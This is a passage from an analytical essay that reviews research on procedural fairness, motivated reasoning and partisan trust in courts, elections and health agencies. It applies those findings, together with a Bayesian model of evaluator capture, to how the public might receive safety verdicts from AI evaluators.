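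Brockner and Wiesenfeld found this pattern in 45 separate samples. Much of the evidence comes from workplaces. *Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity* (1994) reports three studies of layoffs, covering workers who had lost their jobs, kept them or knew they were about to lose them. They reacted worse to more severe outcomes only when they thought the procedure was unfair. In a laboratory experiment that Brockner and Wiesenfeld review, Jerald Greenberg underpaid some students for a clerical task and then measured how much money they stole. The underpaid students stole most when the procedure had also been unfair.

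The pattern is probably real, but it is less regular than the 45 samples make it look. Brockner and Wiesenfeld included a study in their main table if it found a significant interaction on at least one major measure. One study of workplace discipline qualified with 5 significant interactions out of 18. They separately list several studies that found no interaction and a few in which the result mattered *more* when the process was fair. They did not calculate an average effect because the studies measured such different reactions.

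In many of the workplace studies, employees rated the fairness of the process after they knew how they had fared, so path C could have influenced their ratings. Someone who was badly hurt by a layoff and still calls it fair may be an unusually loyal employee who would have reacted mildly anyway. Esaiasson and colleagues also looked for an interaction between the result and perceived fairness and found no evidence of one. Their participants also rated fairness after learning the result, so path C could have influenced those ratings too.

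### When people are sure of the right answer

A fair process may do even less for people who see the result as a moral matter. Linda Skitka calls a strong position that someone holds as an expression of their core values a *moral mandate*. In *Do the Means Always Justify the Ends* (2002), she studied people's views on abortion, civil rights and immigration. When the Supreme Court or a state referendum threatened their position, the strength of their moral mandate predicted whether they would accept the decision, but their earlier judgment of the institution's fairness did not.

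Experiments on a murder trial support the same conclusion. Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, gave 136 students different versions of a newspaper story. The defendant was clearly guilty, clearly innocent or possibly either. The detective was honest or lied to get a search warrant, and the jury convicted or acquitted. When readers knew whether the defendant was guilty, the verdict's correctness explained 41% of the variation in how fair they thought the outcome was, and the procedure explained 3%. When guilt was unclear, the procedure explained 8% and the verdict made no difference.

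The 8% narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so Skitka and Houston ran a second experiment with a more extreme violation. The defendant was either executed after a proper trial or shot on his way to court by a victim's father. Readers who knew whether he was guilty saw the two deaths as about equally fair or unfair. Only those who were unsure thought the trial made his death fairer.

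These experiments measure disagreement about the facts as well as moral conviction. When readers with inside knowledge of the crime called the acquittal of a guilty man unfair, they were also saying that the jury had got the facts wrong. A safety verdict can be wrong about the facts too, but few people will have inside knowledge of whether a model is dangerous, although many may feel certain. Campaigners who believe that a model threatens lives may react like the readers who knew the truth, while customers with no firm view may react more like the readers who were unsure. If so, an evaluator's procedures will matter most to people who have not made up their minds.

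The psychologists Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler questioned whether moral conviction really overrides concerns about fair process. In their reply, *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* (2008), Skitka and Mullen argue that people's views of procedural fairness before a decision have little or no effect on whether those with strong convictions accept it. It makes sense to rely on these earlier views because the result cannot yet have influenced them. Skitka and Mullen concede that they sometimes predict how fair people think the process was afterwards. A reputation for fairness may therefore protect an evaluator from some accusations of cheating, even if it does not persuade campaigners to accept the verdict.

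### Accepting a decision and supporting the decision-maker

An experiment in Portugal followed the Swedish design and got the opposite result. Magalhães and Abril, in *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, asked 939 people to imagine that their mayor had to choose between restoring neglected heritage sites and making public buildings accessible to disabled people. The mayor always chose accessibility, but the procedure varied. In the version about voice, for example, the mayor either let citizens speak at a public meeting or decided in private.

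| What varied | Effect of a fair procedure on satisfaction | Effect of a favorable result on satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Neutrality | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Transparency | 0.48 | 0.20 |

(Magalhães and Abril standardized their coefficients, so the sizes are not comparable with the Swedish ones.)

Esaiasson and colleagues asked whether people would accept the decision, while Magalhães and Abril asked how satisfied they were with the mayor's office. Brockner and Wiesenfeld report the same division in earlier research, where fair outcomes mattered more for satisfaction with a decision and fair procedures mattered more for opinions of the institution that made it. Gulevich and colleagues also found that perceived fairness correlated more strongly with attitudes toward political institutions (0.51) than with attitudes toward particular decisions and rules (0.40). An evaluator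 with good procedures may therefore keep some of a developer's respect even while the developer disputes the verdict.

Other features of the Portuguese experiment made procedure more likely to outweigh the result. Both projects were worthwhile, so the losers did not lose much. The unfairness was also blatant. In the neutrality version, the mayor consulted either independent experts or only local leaders from the mayor's own party. Most of the Swedish experiments, by contrast, compared procedures that a reasonable person could defend. Magalhães and Abril also recruited participants through social networks and academic sites, which may have attracted people with an unusual interest in how government works.

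They also tested for the process-outcome interaction. In all three versions, the result mattered less to people who thought the process was fair, but the effect was statistically significant only in the transparency version, where the mayor either published the documents before the decision or released them afterwards on request. This is modest support for the interaction.

### Personal decisions and policy decisions

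Part of the disagreement in this research may come from the kind of decision studied. Rejecting one person's building permit is a personal decision, while raising taxes is a policy decision because it affects many people at once. Esaiasson and colleagues point out that most research on procedural fairness is about personal decisions. Research on losers' consent has a similar gap. It has mostly stayed within elections, as Remcho notes in *Determinants of Citizens' Acceptance of Salient Policy Decisions*.

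Process is likely to matter more in personal decisions. Someone at a hearing can see whether the official listens, and what they say may change the result, whereas one person among thousands in a public consultation is unlikely to change it. An employee will also face the same boss again, so a fair procedure now is a reason to expect better results later. But process can also matter in decisions that apply to a whole group. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review includes a company-wide smoking ban, which fell hardest on heavy smokers. Careful explanation and considerate treatment increased their acceptance of the ban the most, although they were still dealing with their own employer.

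For the developer, a safety verdict resembles a personal decision, because the evaluator tests that company's model, can give the company a hearing and will probably test its next model. For everyone else, it is a policy decision made by people they never meet. Giving the developer two weeks to answer the findings might therefore soften its engineers' reaction but do nothing to soften the campaigners' reaction when the evaluator clears the model. This is a guess from research on individuals, and a company with investors to answer to may care less about respectful treatment than an employee does.

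Earlier experiments by Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist, which Esaiasson and colleagues summarize, come closer to the public's position. Earle and Siegrist asked people in Switzerland and the United States about experts' risk-management decisions and varied whether the public had a say. When the issue was important to people, the procedure did not affect their reactions.

### From Swedish classrooms to safety verdicts

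Vignettes probably exaggerate the effect of the result, which averaged 0.39 in the Swedish vignettes and 0.21 in the classes with real money. The topic does not explain the difference, because two of the vignettes asked students to imagine the same choice the classes faced, between charity and a celebration. The effect in those two was 0.51 and 0.53, though each had fewer than 70 participants. People who only imagine losing may overestimate how much they would resist, or classmates who have to get along may be quicker to accept a decision. The effect of the arrangement was also smaller with real money (0.02 against 0.05), so using vignettes does not seem to have masked a large benefit of fair procedure.

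The use of students is less of a concern. In the Swedish vignettes, adults reacted much as students did, and Gulevich and colleagues found no significant difference between student and adult samples in the link between perceived fairness and political attitudes. Their comparison covers only that link (path B), so it doesn't show whether adults are better than students at noticing when a procedure is fair.

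A bigger difference is that the Swedish researchers asked everyone for a preference before announcing the decision, which made every participant a winner or a loser. Many people have no settled side on AI, so the average effect of a safety verdict on the public would probably be smaller than 0.33, even if those who do have one reacted as strongly as the participants did. For a developer with a product launch at stake, the effect could be much larger than it was for a class with $290 at stake.

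These experiments also cover only some of the arrangements that matter for AI. Swedish councils, school administrators and referendums all have an accepted right to make decisions. Esaiasson and colleagues conclude that a "decent democratic authority" has little to gain from improving its procedures further, but a secret test, or an evaluator that depends on the developer for money, could still do harm. The biased vote in experiment 18 and the blatantly unfair mayor in Portugal suggest that people react when a procedure is bad enough and they can see it.

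Finally, each Swedish experiment stopped after one decision. Esaiasson and colleagues suggest that fair arrangements may build trust in an authority over the long term, even if they do little to make a particular decision acceptable. An evaluator that tests dozens of models a year would have many chances to build such trust. Measuring it would require following the same people through a series of verdicts, including some that go against them.

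## Why an unwelcome result lowers trust in the process

People in the Swedish experiments rated the same procedure as less fair when they disliked the decision (path C). One possible reason is that people look harder for flaws in a process after an unwelcome result. They may also take a verdict they believe is wrong as evidence that the evaluator does poor work, or believe leaders on their own side who attack the process. An evaluator would have to respond differently in each case. A record of accurate verdicts should reassure someone who had concluded that the evaluator was careless, but it may never reach someone who hears about the evaluator only from a hostile party leader.

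### Looking harder for flaws

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of motivated reasoning in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She argued that people search for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and adopt it only if they can build a case that might convince a neutral observer. An engineer whose company has just received a "do not release" verdict therefore needs grounds for thinking the test was unfair, and can usually find some, such as a small sample or an unrealistic task.

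In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Charles Taber and Milton Lodge asked students to judge arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action evenhandedly. The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They spent longer on the opposing arguments, mostly thinking of objections, and when they could choose what to read, they preferred sources that shared their views. The bias was generally stronger among students who knew more about politics, possibly because their knowledge made it easier to find objections.

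Those experiments were about arguments, whereas Doherty and Wolak (2012), in *When Do the Ends Justify the Means?*, studied how people judge a political process. Participants judged a process on the facts when it was clearly fair or clearly unfair, but relied more on their existing views of the policy it produced when its fairness was ambiguous. This fits Kunda's account, since people can find support for either conclusion in an ambiguous process. It may also help explain why procedure mattered more in the Portuguese experiment, where the unfairness was blatant.

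Political experience does not seem to remove the bias. In *The moment you decide, you divide* (2020), Peter Esaiasson and Patrik Öhberg found that politicians, like other citizens, judge the fairness of a process partly by its result. Politicians set evaluators' budgets and legal powers, so a legislator who dislikes a verdict could sincerely conclude that the testing process is broken and vote to cut its funding.

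### Seeing less in the same conduct

The result also affects what people think officials did. Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2017), in *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*, asked 975 Swedish adults whether it should be easier for immigrants to stay permanently. Participants then read that politicians had gone ahead with a proposal to do this or dropped it. Some read that the politicians had followed a public debate closely, some that they had also explained their own views, and some that there had been no significant debate. Everyone rated how far the politicians had found out what citizens wanted, explained the policy and tried to accommodate citizens' wishes.

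Among participants who read the same account of the politicians' conduct, those who got the decision they wanted rated the politicians about 1.2 points more responsive on a scale from 0 to 10. Reading that the politicians had listened raised the rating by about 1.5 points, and reading that they had listened and explained raised it by 2.0. The decision therefore affected the rating more than half as much as the conduct did, even though participants had just read about the conduct. A favorable decision had a much larger effect on trust, raising it by 3.3 points, compared with 1.2 or 1.3 for listening, with or without explaining.

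The losers may have read the facts correctly. In the description, the politicians only *stated* that they had followed the debate, so someone who then saw them make what looked like a bad decision had some reason to doubt the statement.

Esaiasson and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real dispute over a plan to restructure the schools in a Swedish suburb. Before and after the decision, they surveyed 214 parents who had signed a petition against the plan. The politicians compromised, which gave about half of the protesters what they wanted. Before the decision, 95% of the parents had a negative view of the plan. Afterwards, 47% were satisfied with the new policy. The satisfied parents also became more satisfied with local democracy, while the dissatisfied ones barely changed. Once the researchers allowed for how responsive each parent thought the politicians had been, satisfaction with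 the decision made almost no further difference to satisfaction with local democracy. Only the satisfied parents seem to have credited the politicians with listening, although both groups had lived through the same months of meetings and arguments.

This is weaker evidence of bias than the experiment. Parents whose children's schools escaped the changes had seen the politicians change course in their favor, which is a good reason to think the politicians had listened. The researchers also did not record which parents' schools had escaped the changes, so they used satisfaction with the decision as a stand-in.

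### Judging the evaluator by its verdict

Even without motivated reasoning, people can lose trust in an evaluator after a verdict they dislike. *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, shows how with a mathematical model of newspapers. Readers in the model can't directly observe a newspaper's quality. When it reports something that conflicts with what they already believe, they conclude that it is more likely to be a poor newspaper, whether or not they wanted the report to be true.

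A safety verdict works in the same way. Suppose everyone thinks an evaluator has a 0.7 probability of being honest. If it is honest, it reaches the right verdict 90% of the time. If not, the industry has *captured* it, meaning that it serves the companies it should be checking, and it always says "safe". Let *d* be the probability, in one person's opinion, that the model is dangerous. An honest evaluator can say "safe" by mistake about a dangerous model or correctly about a safe one:

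*P("safe" if honest) = 0.1 × d + 0.9 × (1 − d)*

*Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, then gives the probability that the evaluator is honest:

*P(honest after "safe") = 0.7 × P("safe" if honest) ÷ [0.7 × P("safe" if honest) + 0.3]*

The table applies the formula to a case in which the evaluator says the model is safe. Before hearing this, a campaigner was 90% sure that the model was dangerous, and a customer was 10% sure.

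| Step | Campaigner (*d* = 0.9) | Customer (*d* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an honest evaluator says "safe" | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 |
| Chance that it is honest and says "safe" | 0.7 × 0.18 = 0.126 | 0.7 × 0.82 = 0.574 |
| Chance that it is captured and says "safe" | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that it is honest, now that it has said "safe" | 0.126 ÷ 0.426 = 0.30 | 0.574 ÷ 0.874 = 0.66 |

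The two people began with the same opinion of the evaluator and saw the same verdict, yet their trust in it now differs by 36 percentage points, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Even the customer trusts the evaluator slightly less than before, because a captured evaluator would always say "safe".

An "unsafe" verdict, by contrast, would convince both people that the evaluator is honest, because a captured evaluator never says "unsafe". The customer could still doubt the verdict, because honest evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. Since he started out thinking the model was probably safe, he would now put the chance of danger at 50%.

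This result depends on everyone suspecting the evaluator of favoring the same side, but developers may instead suspect that campaigners have captured it. Suppose people split the 0.3 evenly between an evaluator that always says "safe" and one that always says "unsafe", giving each 0.15. After a "safe" verdict, the campaigner's trust falls from 0.70 to 0.46 and the customer's rises to 0.79. After an "unsafe" verdict, the campaigner's trust rises to 0.79 and the customer's falls to 0.46. This pattern is much more like the one in the election surveys.

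Disagreement can also grow with each verdict. In the simpler case, where people suspect only capture by industry, if the evaluator clears a second model about which the two people hold the same opposing views, the campaigner now puts the chance that the evaluator is honest at 0.07 and the customer puts it at 0.61. Campaigners who see every model cleared could therefore lose nearly all their trust in an honest evaluator while reasoning correctly at every step.

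A gap in trust after a verdict may therefore arise only because the two sides disagreed about the model beforehand, so the gap alone doesn't show that either side is biased. A loss of trust can still be unreasonable. The campaigner may have reached her 90% through wishful thinking or by reading only one side, and updating by Bayes' rule then carries that error into her opinion of the evaluator.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also concluded that if readers take agreement as a sign of quality, a newspaper can improve its reputation by telling them what they already believe. An evaluator that needs the goodwill of one faction has the same incentive. In the model, the incentive weakens when readers can later find out what was true.

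### When people expect bias

By the same formula, the result should matter less when the evaluator has a better reputation. If the campaigner and the customer both start out 95% sure that the evaluator is honest, instead of 70%, a "safe" verdict lowers the campaigner's confidence to 77% and the customer's to 94%. The gap between them shrinks from 36 points to 17.

Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008), in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, tested a similar idea with two groups of 128 Swedish students. An *out-group authority* is a decision-maker from a different group than the person affected. In the first experiment, students imagined working in a company's Blue department. A manager from the Red department had to choose them or a Red colleague to lead a project. Students read that the manager often or never favored Red employees, that they themselves could or could not argue their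 case, and that they were or were not chosen.

The second experiment put students in a real situation. They did a computer task and learned that a supervisor would award a bonus prize to them or to another worker. They also learned that the supervisor shared the other worker's style of thinking, and that earlier participants had rated the supervisor as either biased or fair. Afterwards they said how much they would like to protest. All the differences below are on seven-point scales.

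| Effect | Authority with a biased reputation | Authority with an unbiased reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: rise in trust and respect after a favorable result | 1.86 | 0.74 |
| Experiment 1: rise in acceptance after a chance to speak | −0.44 | 0.67 |
| Experiment 2: rise in wish to protest after an unfavorable result | 0.73 | −0.25 |
| Experiment 2: fall in wish to protest after a chance to speak | 0.20 | 1.41 |

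In both experiments, a chance to speak increased acceptance and reduced the wish to protest only when students expected the authority to be fair, and this difference was statistically significant. The result students received seemed to matter more when they expected bias, as the formula predicts, but the evidence for this is weaker. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance on trust and respect and was weaker still on protest. Ståhl and colleagues found no reliable difference in acceptance.

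They also looked at why students wanted to protest. When the supervisor had a reputation for bias, students who lost the prize tended to think the decision was less fair, and this judgment explained part of their wish to protest. A reaction that looks selfish may therefore come partly from a belief that the authority has discriminated. That belief could be a sensible inference from what the students knew about the supervisor. But the supervisor's reputation also gave them the kind of grounds that Kunda thought motivated reasoners need, so the experiment can't settle whether the belief came from sensible inference or motivated reasoning.

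The finding about speaking is more useful to an evaluator. For example, a national testing center might give a foreign developer two weeks to answer its findings. If the developer's staff believe the center exists to protect domestic competitors, they may see the hearing as a formality and be no more willing to accept the verdict than if they had not been heard.

### What leaders say about the loss

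Clinton's surveys could not separate the effect of a result from the effect of what leaders said about it. An experiment can separate them by varying what people hear about a result that has already happened. *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) reports such an experiment, conducted after the 2018 US midterms. President Trump and other prominent Republicans had alleged fraud on Twitter without evidence while officials were still counting votes.

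The researchers showed 4,283 Americans one of four sets of posts: non-political posts, four of the fraud claims, eight of them, or four claims with four corrections from news organizations. They combined each person's answers to seven questions about the election into one confidence score. The table compares the other three groups with the group that saw non-political posts. Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread.

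| Posts | Everyone | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Four fraud claims | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Eight fraud claims | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| Four fraud claims and four corrections | −0.09 | −0.18 |

A drop of 0.27 would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 39th percentile, if the scores follow a bell curve. That is a noticeable effect for eight short posts, but the researchers measured it immediately, so it may have faded. Confidence fell significantly only among Republicans, whose own leaders had made the claims. The difference between the parties was clear only among people who saw eight claims.

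The corrections made almost no difference to Republicans. Across the whole sample, the drop was about a third smaller with corrections, but that difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The corrections came from the Associated Press, PBS NewsHour and the New York Times, and Berlinski and colleagues suggest that Republicans might have paid more attention to conservative outlets or Republican officials.

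The harm was fairly specific. The posts did not reduce people's belief that ballots are secure from tampering, which none of the claims had questioned, and they had almost no effect on support for democracy. People seem to have accepted what the leaders alleged without becoming suspicious of everything. Some may have given answers they didn't believe to show loyalty to their party, which researchers call *expressive responding*. The experiment could not distinguish these people from those who had changed their minds.

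Claims of fraud don't always lower voters' confidence in elections. Berlinski and colleagues cite a study that followed the same voters before the 2016 election, when Trump repeatedly alleged fraud, and found no measurable change in his supporters' confidence. Another study found that their confidence rose after he won. A leader's fraud claims may therefore lower confidence most when the leader's side has lost.

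Most voters can't inspect a count themselves, so following a leader can be a sensible shortcut. Someone who has found a politician reliable on other matters has some reason to believe that politician about the count. The shortcut is less reliable when the leader has just lost, because the leader then has an obvious motive to blame the process.

### How to tell the explanations apart

To distinguish motivated reasoning from judgments based on prior beliefs, researchers would have to ask people what they want the verdict to be and, separately, what they believe about the model. Surveys that sort people only by party can't separate the two, because voters who want a candidate to win usually also expect it. Safety verdicts are better test cases. For example, a hospital manager might badly want a model that she suspects is dangerous. If the model fails the test, motivated reasoning should make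 her trust the evaluator less, because she has lost something she wanted. But if she judges the evaluator by whether its verdict matches her own view of the model, her trust should rise or stay the same.

| Observation | Motivated reasoning | Inference from the verdict | Leaders' cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person wants the model but believes it is dangerous, and the verdict is "unsafe" | Trust falls | Trust holds or rises | Trust follows what leaders say |
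| People learn the verdict before any leader comments | Trust moves at once | Trust moves at once | Trust doesn't move yet |
| People get good direct evidence of how accurate the evaluator is | The gap shrinks if the evidence is hard to dispute | The gap shrinks | The gap shrinks little while leaders keep objecting |

Researchers could also ask each person, before the verdict, how likely the model is to be dangerous, how likely the evaluator is to be honest and how accurate an honest evaluator would be, then calculate how far trust should fall under Bayes' rule. If the campaigner's trust dropped to 0.10 when the formula gives 0.30, her prior beliefs would not explain the extra drop of 0.20. People are bad at stating precise probabilities, so this check would work better for the average of a large group than for any one person.

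The explanations can also reinforce each other. When a chief executive calls an evaluator corrupt, employees who believe the accusation will trust the evaluator's honesty less, so the next unwelcome verdict will look more suspicious to them. The accusation also gives employees who already dislike the verdict a reason to reject it. A survey taken after the verdict would measure only the combined effect.

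### Verdicts that few people can check

Judging whether a model can help a beginner make a pathogen takes knowledge of biology, AI and experimental design. Few people have all three, and some of the details may be too dangerous to publish.

If motivated reasoning is the main cause, publishing more technical detail may not reassure the losing side. Every such test involves debatable choices about which tasks to set, how many attempts to allow and whom to count as a beginner. The developer's own experts are best able to find fault with those choices, and Taber and Lodge's results suggest that they could also be the most biased readers of the report. Simple rules that are hard to misread would give them less to dispute. If this explanation is right, people with no stake in the verdict should hardly react to it.

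If people are judging the evaluator by its verdict, the gap in trust should depend on what they already believed about the danger, even among people with nothing to gain or lose. The gap should also be wide, because people who can't assess the test have little besides the verdict to go on. Similarly, employees facing a relocation relied more on how fair the result seemed when they had less time to find out how their employer had decided. Outsiders are in much the same position with the American cyber review, because its benchmark is classified. An evaluator could narrow the gap by showing how well it evaluates systems whose dangers experts already know. If people suspect it of favoring developers, a well-founded "unsafe" verdict would greatly improve its reputation, even among some who disagree with the verdict.

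If leaders' cues matter most, the public will barely react until a politician, an executive or a prominent campaigner comments. Many people would then form a first opinion of an evaluator they had never heard of, and the gap could appear between supporters of different parties who have no stake in the model. Leaders could also use that influence to raise trust. If the pattern in the fraud experiment holds, an attack on the pathogen test would damage trust in that test but might leave confidence in the evaluator's other work largely intact.

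## Courts, health agencies and vote audits

Elections are contests between parties, so people unsurprisingly judge them as partisans. Courts, health agencies and vote auditors claim to answer questions of law, science or arithmetic regardless of who benefits. AI evaluators make the same kind of claim. If such a claim kept trust from depending on outcomes, people who disliked an institution's decisions would trust it nearly as much as people who liked them.

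### Support for a ruling and support for the court

The political scientist David Easton distinguished two kinds of support in work published in 1965 and 1975. *Specific support* is satisfaction with what an institution has been doing. *Diffuse support* is lasting loyalty to the institution itself, and is close to legitimacy. A developer that is furious about a failed test but would oppose closing the testing center has little specific support for the center but much diffuse support.

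Researchers measure diffuse support for the US Supreme Court by asking whether people would accept fundamental changes to it. One standard question is whether it might be better to do away with the Court if it made many decisions that people disagreed with.

For decades, Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers about the Supreme Court. Davis and Hitt (2026), in *Supremely Polarizing*, trace the usual explanation to James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira, who argued that people are exposed to the Court's ceremony and symbols as they learn about it, and come to see it as different from other political institutions. In their account, a disappointing ruling lowers people's opinion of the Court's work without making them question its right to decide. If a ruling does more damage, people's attachment to values such as the rule of law should gradually restore their support.

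In *On the Ideological Foundations of Supreme Court Legitimacy in the American Public*, Bartels and Johnston (2013) challenged this view, arguing that legitimacy depends on how far the Court's decisions seem from a person's own preferences. Earlier researchers assumed the Court was conservative, so they looked for weaker support among liberals. But conservatives who think the Court is too liberal may also support it less, and a simple comparison of liberals with conservatives would hide this. Gibson and Michael Nelson disagreed with Bartels and Johnston, concluding in 2014 that specific support had at best a small direct relationship with diffuse support.

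Both sides drew on Easton, whose position was more complicated than either. He thought diffuse support normally didn't depend on performance in the short run, but that years of discontent could wear it away and a sudden shock could make it collapse. Davis and Hitt point out that an experiment in which people read about a single unwelcome ruling is therefore a poor test of his theory. In their own survey of April 2024, people with the highest specific support scored 0.62 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of diffuse support than people with the lowest, after allowing for party, views on abortion and other differences. The link is strong, but a single survey can't show which kind of support influenced the other.

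### Before and after *Dobbs*

In June 2022 the Supreme Court decided *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, which ended the constitutional right to abortion that *Roe v. Wade* had established in 1973. Most Americans supported legal abortion, and overturning *Roe* had long been a Republican goal. *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, by Clark, Paluck and colleagues, draws on a survey of 2,133 adults about the Court that happened to take place in April, before a draft of the ruling leaked on May 2. The researchers surveyed the same people again after the leak and after the ruling, and 74% answered all three times. The table shows how many points their ratings of the Court's legitimacy changed on a 100-point scale.

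| Period | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| After the leak | −6.5 | +3.2 |
| After the ruling | −4.8 | +4.6 |
| Total | −11.3 | +7.8 |

The difference-in-differences is 19.1 points on this scale, which isn't comparable with the 40-point shift in the share of people who trusted the 2024 vote count, though the direction is the same. Separate samples of about 5,000 people at each later stage gave almost identical results.

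The leak makes this unusually good evidence because nobody expected it and the Court issued no other widely noticed decision between the April survey and the leak. By contrast, the Court ruled on guns and religion in the days around the final opinion. After the leak, Republicans thought better of the Court and Democrats thought worse of it, even though the breach of the Court's own procedure might have lowered everyone's opinion. Clark and colleagues reasonably conclude that the content of the draft mattered more to people than how it became public.

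Their measure mixes the two kinds of support. It averages five questions, including whether the Court gets too mixed up in politics and whether people can usually trust it to make rulings that are right for the country. A Democrat could answer both unfavorably because of *Dobbs* and still accept the Court's right to decide. But Democrats also became more willing to change the institution. Their support for limiting justices' terms rose relative to Republicans' by 7.8 points after the leak and by another 7.9 after the ruling, so some of the damage was to diffuse support.

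The ruling didn't persuade people who opposed it. Support for overturning *Roe* rose after the leak, but mainly among Republicans, and the panel's personal views on whether abortion should be legal did not change measurably. People's estimates of when a fetus becomes viable did change. The law at issue banned most abortions after 15 weeks, and after the ruling the average estimate fell by about a week, from just above 15 weeks to just below. Clark and colleagues found no clear difference between the parties in this shift. People who have lost trust in an evaluator might similarly keep using a threshold that it made familiar.

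### How long the damage lasted

Gibson (2024), in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, accepted that *Dobbs* had reduced public support for the Court, which his theory said rulings rarely do. The share of people who gave no supportive answer to any of three questions about the Court rose from about 30% in his surveys before the ruling to a little over 40% in both July 2022 and February 2023. Support had not recovered after half a year, though he surveyed different people each time and so couldn't track individuals.

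He also found signs that the ruling was becoming less important. In 2022, a set of factors that included people's reactions to *Dobbs* explained 40% of the variation in support for the Court. By 2023 the same factors explained 26%, and adding people's commitment to democratic values raised this to 44%. Gibson suggests that these values may have begun to rebuild support, but he did not measure them in 2022, so he can't tell whether their influence had grown.

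Davis and Hitt's surveys cover a longer period and show little recovery. They found little difference between the parties from 2012 to 2016. By September 2020, before *Dobbs* but after two bitter confirmation fights, Democrats' diffuse support was 11 points below Republicans' on a 100-point scale. Democrats' support fell 13 points by May 2022, just after the draft opinion leaked, and 7 more after the ruling. It then rebounded slightly but was still low in December 2024. Clark and colleagues found a fall of 6.5 points after the leak, so if the two scales are comparable, about half of the 13-point drop happened before the leak. This supports Davis and Hitt's view that Democrats were reacting to a long series of defeats, of which *Dobbs* was the most visible.

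Davis and Hitt also found that Republicans, the winners, did not support the Court more after the ruling, which conflicts with the 4.6-point rise that Clark and colleagues measured at the same stage. Between May 2022 and April 2024, roughly three-quarters of the panelists in both parties became less supportive. (Davis and Hitt give 77% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans, but the numbers of people they report work out at 81% and 79%.) Since their panel began after the leak, it may have missed an early rise among Republicans. In either case, the losers' support changed more than the winners', which is the reverse of what happened after the 2024 election.

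The cushion that Gibson described seems to exist, although it is thinner than he thought. In August 2024, 71% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats trusted the Court to act in the interest of people like them, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Trust in U.S. Supreme Court Continues to Sink* (2024). The parties differed less when the center asked about the Court's place in government.

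### When the Court ruled against the other side

In its 2025–2026 term, the Supreme Court rejected President Trump's legal basis for tariffs and struck down his order limiting birthright citizenship, although he won several other cases. Gallup's *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (2026) reports that Republicans' approval of the Court's work fell from 79% in September 2025 to 58% in July 2026. In 2015, after rulings for same-sex marriage and the Affordable Care Act, it was 18%.

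The size of the latest fall is uncertain. The Marquette Law School Poll (2026) shows Republican approval falling only from 81% to 74% over almost the same months. In the same poll, Republicans were equally likely to approve of the Court whether they thought it ruled for Trump often or rarely. That counts against the simple explanation that Republicans punished the Court for defying the president. But some Republicans dislike Trump and may have welcomed his defeats, which could offset the disappointment of others.

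Democrats gave the Court little credit for these rulings. In the Marquette survey, 91% of them favored its decision to stop Trump from removing a member of the Federal Reserve Board, yet only 22% approved of the Court, up from 19% the previous September. The public as a whole favored 11 of the 13 decisions in the survey, but only 47% approved of the Court. Approval evidently depends on more than how many rulings people like. Democrats probably give more weight to the Court's six conservative justices than to any one case.

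Disappointing both parties narrowed the partisan gap in approval of the Supreme Court but didn't make the Court popular. Jones and Hogenboom-Jones, in *Record Party Gaps in Job Approval of Supreme Court, Congress*, found a record 64-point gap in July 2025. A year later the gap was 46 points, and overall approval had dropped to 33%, the lowest Gallup has recorded. An evaluator that begins to rule against its former supporters can't count on gaining enough trust from its former critics to offset the loss.

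These approval ratings measure specific support, and Gibson warns in *Performance Evaluations Are Not Legitimacy Judgments* against treating them as anything more. The fall in approval among Republicans in 2026 therefore doesn't show that Republicans have come to doubt the Court's right to decide.

### Health agencies after the change of administration

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) resemble an AI evaluator more closely than a court does. They judge risks that most people can't assess for themselves, and they work under a health secretary whom the president appoints. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a former anti-vaccine activist, became health secretary in 2025.

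Trust in the CDC has become partisan. KFF's *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* reports that the share of Republicans who trusted the agency fell from 90% in March 2020 to 40% in September 2023. It recovered somewhat after Trump's victory and Kennedy's appointment, just as trust among Democrats began to fall. WYDaily (2025), also citing KFF polling, reports a similar rise among Republicans and fall among Democrats in trust in the FDA. The Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary* (2026) gives later figures for the CDC, and the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year* (2026) describes a separate poll.

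| What people trusted | Period | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FDA's information about vaccines | September 2023 to spring 2025 | 86% to 67% | 42% to 52% |
| The CDC's information about vaccines | April 2025 to January 2026 | About 70% to 55% | 51% to 43% |
| The CDC's health recommendations | 2025 to 2026 | 92% to 34% | 63% to 67% |

Harvard's result for Democrats is far worse than KFF's, probably because they asked different questions. Someone may distrust the CDC's current recommendations but still expect it to publish reliable information.

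The FDA figures look like the pattern in elections, with each party's supporters trusting the agency more when their own president was in office. But Kennedy arrived with the new administration, so the figures can't show that the president's party caused the difference. A Democrat who trusted the FDA less in the spring of 2025 may have been reacting to Trump or expecting Kennedy, a critic of vaccines, to make the agency's vaccine advice worse.

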